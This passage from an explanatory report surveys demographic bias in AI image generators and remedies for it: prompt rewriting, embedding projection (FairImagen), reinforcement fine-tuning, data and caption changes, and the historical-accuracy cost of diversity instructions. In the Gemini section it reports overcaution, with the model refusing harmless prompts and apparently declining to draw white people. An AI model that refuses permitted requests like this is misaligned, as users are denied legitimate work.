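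Rewriting can also depart from what the user wanted. OpenAI reports that early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human traits to non-human things. Adding a second rewriting step raised the score for following the company's guidelines from 64 to between 75 and 77 on an internal test. OpenAI launched without that step because of the trade-off with speed and user experience.

Some evidence suggests that automatically rewriting prompts makes it harder for users to get the image they want. *ChatGPT image bias*, a newsletter article (Popular AI, 2026), cites an experiment in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target images. Rewriting cancelled 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2. That figure covers every kind of rewriting, and words about race or sex may account for little of it.

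*KG-FairDiff* (2026) describes a system meant to control prompt rewriting more tightly. The system looks up five relevant entries in a hand-built collection of about 1,200 facts about stereotypes and cultures. GPT-4o then rewrites the prompt and scores the new version for bias. The system accepts the new version only if its score is high enough and its meaning is close to the original's. Otherwise it tries again, up to five times.

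On Stable Diffusion, this rewriting raised the effective number of age groups by 1.55. The effective number is close to 1 when one group dominates, and equals the number of groups when all are equally common. The software also detected 395 fewer faces after rewriting, so some pictures probably lost people or showed them less clearly. Balance got worse on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers attribute to safety filters and conflicting cultural cues.

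### What OpenAI reports now

OpenAI last published detailed figures in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which compares DALL-E 3 with the image generator that replaced it in ChatGPT. Its table covers prompts that asked for one person, such as "a doctor", without specifying race or gender.

| Apparent group | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
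| Latino | 1% | 5% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI describes this as a broader range, which is true by its measure of overall variety. But the combined share of the three Asian groups fell from 7% to 4%, even though most of the world's people live in Asia. The addendum gives no figures for age.

Ten months later, Balestrio's audit of a successor, GPT Image 1.5, found almost only White faces. The product did not necessarily get worse, because the two tests used different classifiers and Balestrio's prompts asked for "a person" and its synonyms instead of a doctor.

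OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, both from 2026, report how well the safety filters stop forbidden images. Neither includes counts of the people depicted by age, sex or race, so they don't settle whether the bias has been corrected. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* describes an informal test from April 2026 in which ChatGPT drew the doctor and the chief executive as white men in their fifties and the nurse as a white woman in her twenties, but single pictures are weak evidence of what the model draws by default.

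Outsiders can at least check for words added to a prompt. Popular AI notes that one of OpenAI's developer interfaces returns the rewritten prompt along with the image. An auditor could submit the prompt "a doctor" a few hundred times and count how many rewrites mention an age or an ethnicity.

### The Gemini episode

In February 2024, Google's Gemini app became the best-known case of a bias correction that went wrong. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and the app's apparent refusal to draw white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating people about three weeks after launching the feature. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the responses "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024).

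Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, blamed two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because users all over the world might ask for football players or someone walking a dog, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than intended and refused harmless prompts.

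The first fault produced the Black Vikings, and the second probably caused the refusals to draw white people. Raghavan doesn't say whether Google had tuned the image generator, the chatbot that passes prompts to it, or both. The episode is therefore good evidence that a rule about variety can produce the wrong images when it is applied regardless of context, but it isn't clear evidence against prompt rewriting.

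### Removing age from the prompt's vector

FairImagen changes the vectors that the text encoder makes from the user's prompt, but not the prompt itself. It works in four steps and doesn't retrain the generator.

The researchers first write a few prompts that name a group, such as "a lady playing computer", and turn them into vectors. Comparing the average vector for each group shows the directions in which the groups differ.

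The method then looks for a smaller space that keeps most of the variation between prompts but leaves out those directions. It chooses a matrix $P$ that minimises

$$-\mathrm{Tr}(P^{\top}\Sigma P)+\lambda\lVert BP\rVert^2,$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the prompt vectors vary and $B$ holds the group averages. The first term rewards keeping information, the second penalises differences between groups, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

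Next, it projects the vector $v$ of a new prompt into that space, giving $v'=PP^{\top}v$. If there were only one unwanted direction $d$, of length 1, and everything else were kept, the result would be

$$v'=v-(v\cdot d)\,d.$$

If the vector for "a librarian" leaned towards "old", this would remove the lean and keep the rest of the meaning.

The last step adds noise along the directions in which the groups differ. Without it, faces come out too neutral. In one example, a firefighter had a beard only when the noise was added. More noise improves the balance but makes the pictures match the prompt less well.

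Fu and colleagues tested the method on three age groups: young (about 18 to 30), middle-aged (31 to 55) and elderly (56 and over). In the table, CLIP measures prompt match, and a model trained on aesthetic ratings measures image quality. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Fairness | Prompt match | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.165 | 0.783 | 0.572 |
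| General instruction to be fair | 0.202 | 0.765 | 0.579 |
| Age group named in each prompt | 0.210 | 0.764 | 0.582 |
| FairQueue (adds the group after the first steps) | 0.318 | 0.749 | 0.617 |
| TBIE (subtracts directions found from group words) | 0.403 | 0.748 | 0.557 |
| FairImagen | 0.412 | 0.742 | 0.558 |
| FairImagen with another encoder, OpenCLIP | 0.450 | 0.738 | 0.563 |

The losses look modest: prompt match drops by 5% to 6% and image quality by about 2%. The gain in fairness is harder to interpret. If each batch of 12 images was scored separately, a score of 0.165 means that about 11 of the 12 people were in the same age group, and 0.45 means about 8 were.

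But then the score of 0.21 makes little sense. The prompts were split equally between young, middle-aged and elderly people, yet about 10 of every 12 people supposedly fell into the same age group. Novikov and colleagues found that the related Stable Diffusion 3.5 follows requested ages quite well. The error more likely comes from DeepFace, the software that estimated the ages, which also failed to recognise most of the unhappy women in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*.

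If DeepFace seldom recognises old faces, FairImagen may have raised its age score by producing more people who look under 31. The researchers don't report the share of each age group, so the results don't show that the method produces more old people. The evidence on sex is stronger. FairImagen raised the sex score from 0.17 to 0.56, and prompts that named the sex scored higher still, as expected.

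### Retraining the generator

Fine-tuning can change a model's default output for everyone who uses it. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, MultiMaxPO. During training, the generator makes a batch of images for each of 1,080 prompts about people, and CLIP scores every image for each racial group and sex. An image is rewarded for a category only if it scores higher in that category than the other images in the batch. The only picture of an Asian woman therefore gets a much larger reward than a fifth picture of a white man.

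If each image clearly shows one category, and category $d$ appears with probability $q_d$, the expected number of categories among $k$ images is

$$\sum_d \big[1-(1-q_d)^k\big].$$

This sum increases with $q_d$ at a rate of $k(1-q_d)^{k-1}$. With $k=5$, the rate is 4.6 for a group that appears 2% of the time and 0.008 for one that appears 80% of the time. During training, the incentive to increase a group's frequency is therefore strongest for the rarest groups, and the sum is largest when all groups are equally common.

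On prompts not used in training, the method raised the fairness score by 0.22 to 0.36 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and by 0.07 to 0.19 on FLUX.1-dev, according to three automatic judges. Image quality and prompt match stayed about the same. The method also outperformed a baseline that, like the method in *HoloFair* (2026), counts people in each category.

These tests covered only race and sex, though age bands could serve as categories too. A bigger worry is that the method rewards the best example of each category. If CLIP gives its highest score for "Indian" to women in saris, training could make Indian people in the images both more common and more stereotyped. Comparing the clothes they wear in images generated before and after training would show whether this happens.

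*LightFair* (2025) adjusts the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5. In a test on age, this reduced the bias score from 0.65 to 0.34, and the images matched their prompts slightly better. However, *LightFair* counts everyone over 39 as old, so a model could meet the target without depicting anyone of retirement age.

Only someone with access to a model's weights can fine-tune it in these ways, so users of closed products depend on the company.

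### Changing the data and the raters

In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) concluded that recent attempts to correct image generators had backfired, and asked whether developers could make the training data more diverse instead. The best test of that idea so far is SDXL-Div, whose extra training on diverse portraits made its faces more varied.

Developers can also correct bias caused by their own filters. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that filtering the training data had created or strengthened biases towards some groups, and that the company tried to bring the filtered model's bias back to the level of an unfiltered model's. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images, which it says reduced a bias against generating women. This let more of those images into the training data, and the company relied on narrower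 filters and a check on finished images to compensate.

Another way to correct a filter's bias is to give more weight in training to the kinds of images it removes most often. If a filter kept 40% of the pictures of young people and only 20% of those of old people, doubling the weight of each remaining picture of an old person would restore the original balance. But the model would train on the same few old faces more often, and the original balance may itself have been skewed.

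Changing the captions may be a cheaper first step. In the earlier made-up example, old women were 20% of the women in the training images but only 7.7% of those captioned plain "woman". If a developer instead added an age to every caption and then deleted it from a random half, old women would make up 20% of the plain "woman" captions too. The random deletion matters because users type plain prompts, and the model needs plain captions to learn how to respond to them.

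Origin is harder to caption than age because a captioning model can only guess it from a face or a costume, and wrong guesses would teach the generator new stereotypes. The photographer's notes or the place where a picture was taken would be more reliable. No one seems to have published a test of captions that state age or origin.

No one seems to have tuned an image generator on ratings from a wider range of countries or ages and then measured the faces it produces. Doing so could have a large effect, because in Cai and colleagues' experiments with video, switching from one reward model to another changed the share of men by up to 35 percentage points. New raters wouldn't necessarily make faces less beautified, though. If people in Lagos and Lima also prefer attractive faces, correcting the reward scores for attractiveness would help more than replacing the raters.

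### Equal shares, real shares or local shares?

Every remedy that changes the default needs a target mix of people, and developers disagree about what that mix should be. FairImagen, MultiMaxPO and *KG-FairDiff* all aim for equal shares for each group. OpenAI's 2022 change aimed to reflect the world's population. Later, according to Popular AI, a researcher extracted ChatGPT instructions to assign ancestries with "EQUAL probability", and the rule was gone a month after that. By 2025, OpenAI's eventual goal was images "more localized to any one user's particular location".

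Giving each group an equal share of the pictures gives rare groups the best chance of appearing, which matters because most people look at only a few pictures. If 10.2% of generated people were over 65, as in the world today, a user who made four pictures would see nobody that old about 65% of the time. If a third were over 65, an equal share among three age groups, that would happen only 20% of the time.

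Equal shares depend on how researchers divide people into groups. FairImagen's five racial groups include one for Asian people, who would get 20% of the images. MultiMaxPO lists Asian and Indian people separately, which raises their combined share to 40%. With the seven groups in OpenAI's table, it would be 43%. The problem is clearer with age. FairFace, the classifier that *KG-FairDiff* relies on, has nine age bands, and the youngest is for children under three. If the researchers used all nine, a perfect score would require a ninth of the surgeons in the images to be that young.

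Matching world population shares avoids such absurdities, but it makes small groups almost invisible and can look wrong locally. A school in Norway that asked for "a classroom" would get mostly Asian and African children. For occupations, using real shares also repeats existing inequalities. Some people reject real shares for that reason, while others want pictures to inform viewers correctly. Both sides can cite AlDahoul and colleagues' experiments, in which six pictures shifted people's estimates.

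A local target would suit many everyday uses, such as a leaflet for a clinic in Osaka. But it would favour each country's majority, and an Indian user might get the same upper-caste northerners whom participants complained about in 2023. In a young country such as Uganda, old people would be even rarer than under world shares. The user's location may also be irrelevant, as when a teacher in Nairobi prepares a lesson about Japan.

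Nizam and Davis propose letting the user choose the target and declaring it, which seems the most defensible approach for a tool with settings. A chatbot that returns one picture still needs a default. For age, the dispute over targets hardly affects what to do next, because in Wei and colleagues' test, people under 40 were far too common whether the target was the age mix of the world, the age mix of any ageing country, or equal shares of young, middle-aged and old adults.

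### The cost to historical accuracy

None of these targets suits a prompt about a real event, because the only correct reference population is the people who took part. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of asking for diversity without regard to who took part. They built 756 test cases, each naming a historical event and a group of participants, such as the Founding Fathers of the United States. GPT-4o used Wikipedia to label which races or sexes had taken part, and two people who checked a sample of the labels judged about 93% of them correct.

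The researchers then asked DALL-E 3 for pictures of the participants, with and without a sentence saying that anyone could belong to the group, whatever their gender, skin colour or race. FairFace classified the faces. The table shows how often the images correctly included or left out each racial group or sex.

| Prompt | Racial groups correct | Sexes correct |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 64.9% | 78.4% |
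| Diversity instruction | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Diversity instruction, plus "Think step by step" | 62.9% | 71.8% |
| Diversity instruction, plus facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 79.3% |

FairFace distinguishes seven racial groups, so the diversity instruction reduced the number it judged correct from about 4.5 to 3.9 per image. That is a real loss of accuracy, but the pictures were already poor without the instruction. FairFace's mistakes must explain some of the errors, but they matter less when comparing prompts.

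A second diversity instruction had a similar effect on race. Its results for sex are unreliable because the published figures for DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion are identical on all four measures, probably due to a copying error.

Adding facts to the prompt more than made up for the loss. A language model took them from Wikipedia passages about the participants. This requires an extra search and more computing, and it didn't work with Stable Diffusion 2.0, which failed to produce meaningful images from such long prompts. Newer products may already do something similar, since ChatGPT Images 2.0 can search the web before generating an image.

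The choice of remedy also matters. When Fu and colleagues tested "a middle ages blacksmith", naming a sex in each prompt produced women as well as men, while FairImagen still produced mostly men. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o's images had the expected attributes in 97% of its tests of historical and other well-specified prompts, compared with 92% for DALL-E 3. A developer can therefore improve both variety and historical accuracy if the system first checks whether the prompt leaves the person's appearance open.

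### What balance leaves untouched

A generator could get a perfect fairness score for race by repeatedly drawing the same five glamorous 25-year-olds, one from each group. The score doesn't measure whether they all look like fashion models, or whether the Indian woman always wears a sari. Stanford HAI's *Demographic Stereotypes* (2023) reported that stereotypes in Stable Diffusion's images persisted despite efforts to reduce them, whether or not the prompt named a group.

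Some remedies may make stereotypes more common. Alsudais's audit suggests that prompt rewriting increases the stereotyped use of traditional dress. *KG-FairDiff*'s collection of facts includes non-Western clothing and customs, which could improve a picture of a wedding but could also put a surgeon in traditional dress where it doesn't belong.

Companies have known for years that their models default to conventional ideals of beauty. In its report on DALL-E 3, OpenAI acknowledges this and warns that it could make people unhappy with their bodies, but the report's section on the subject describes no remedy. Mannering and colleagues' correction for reward scores is the most direct attempt at one so far, but it has not been tested in training.
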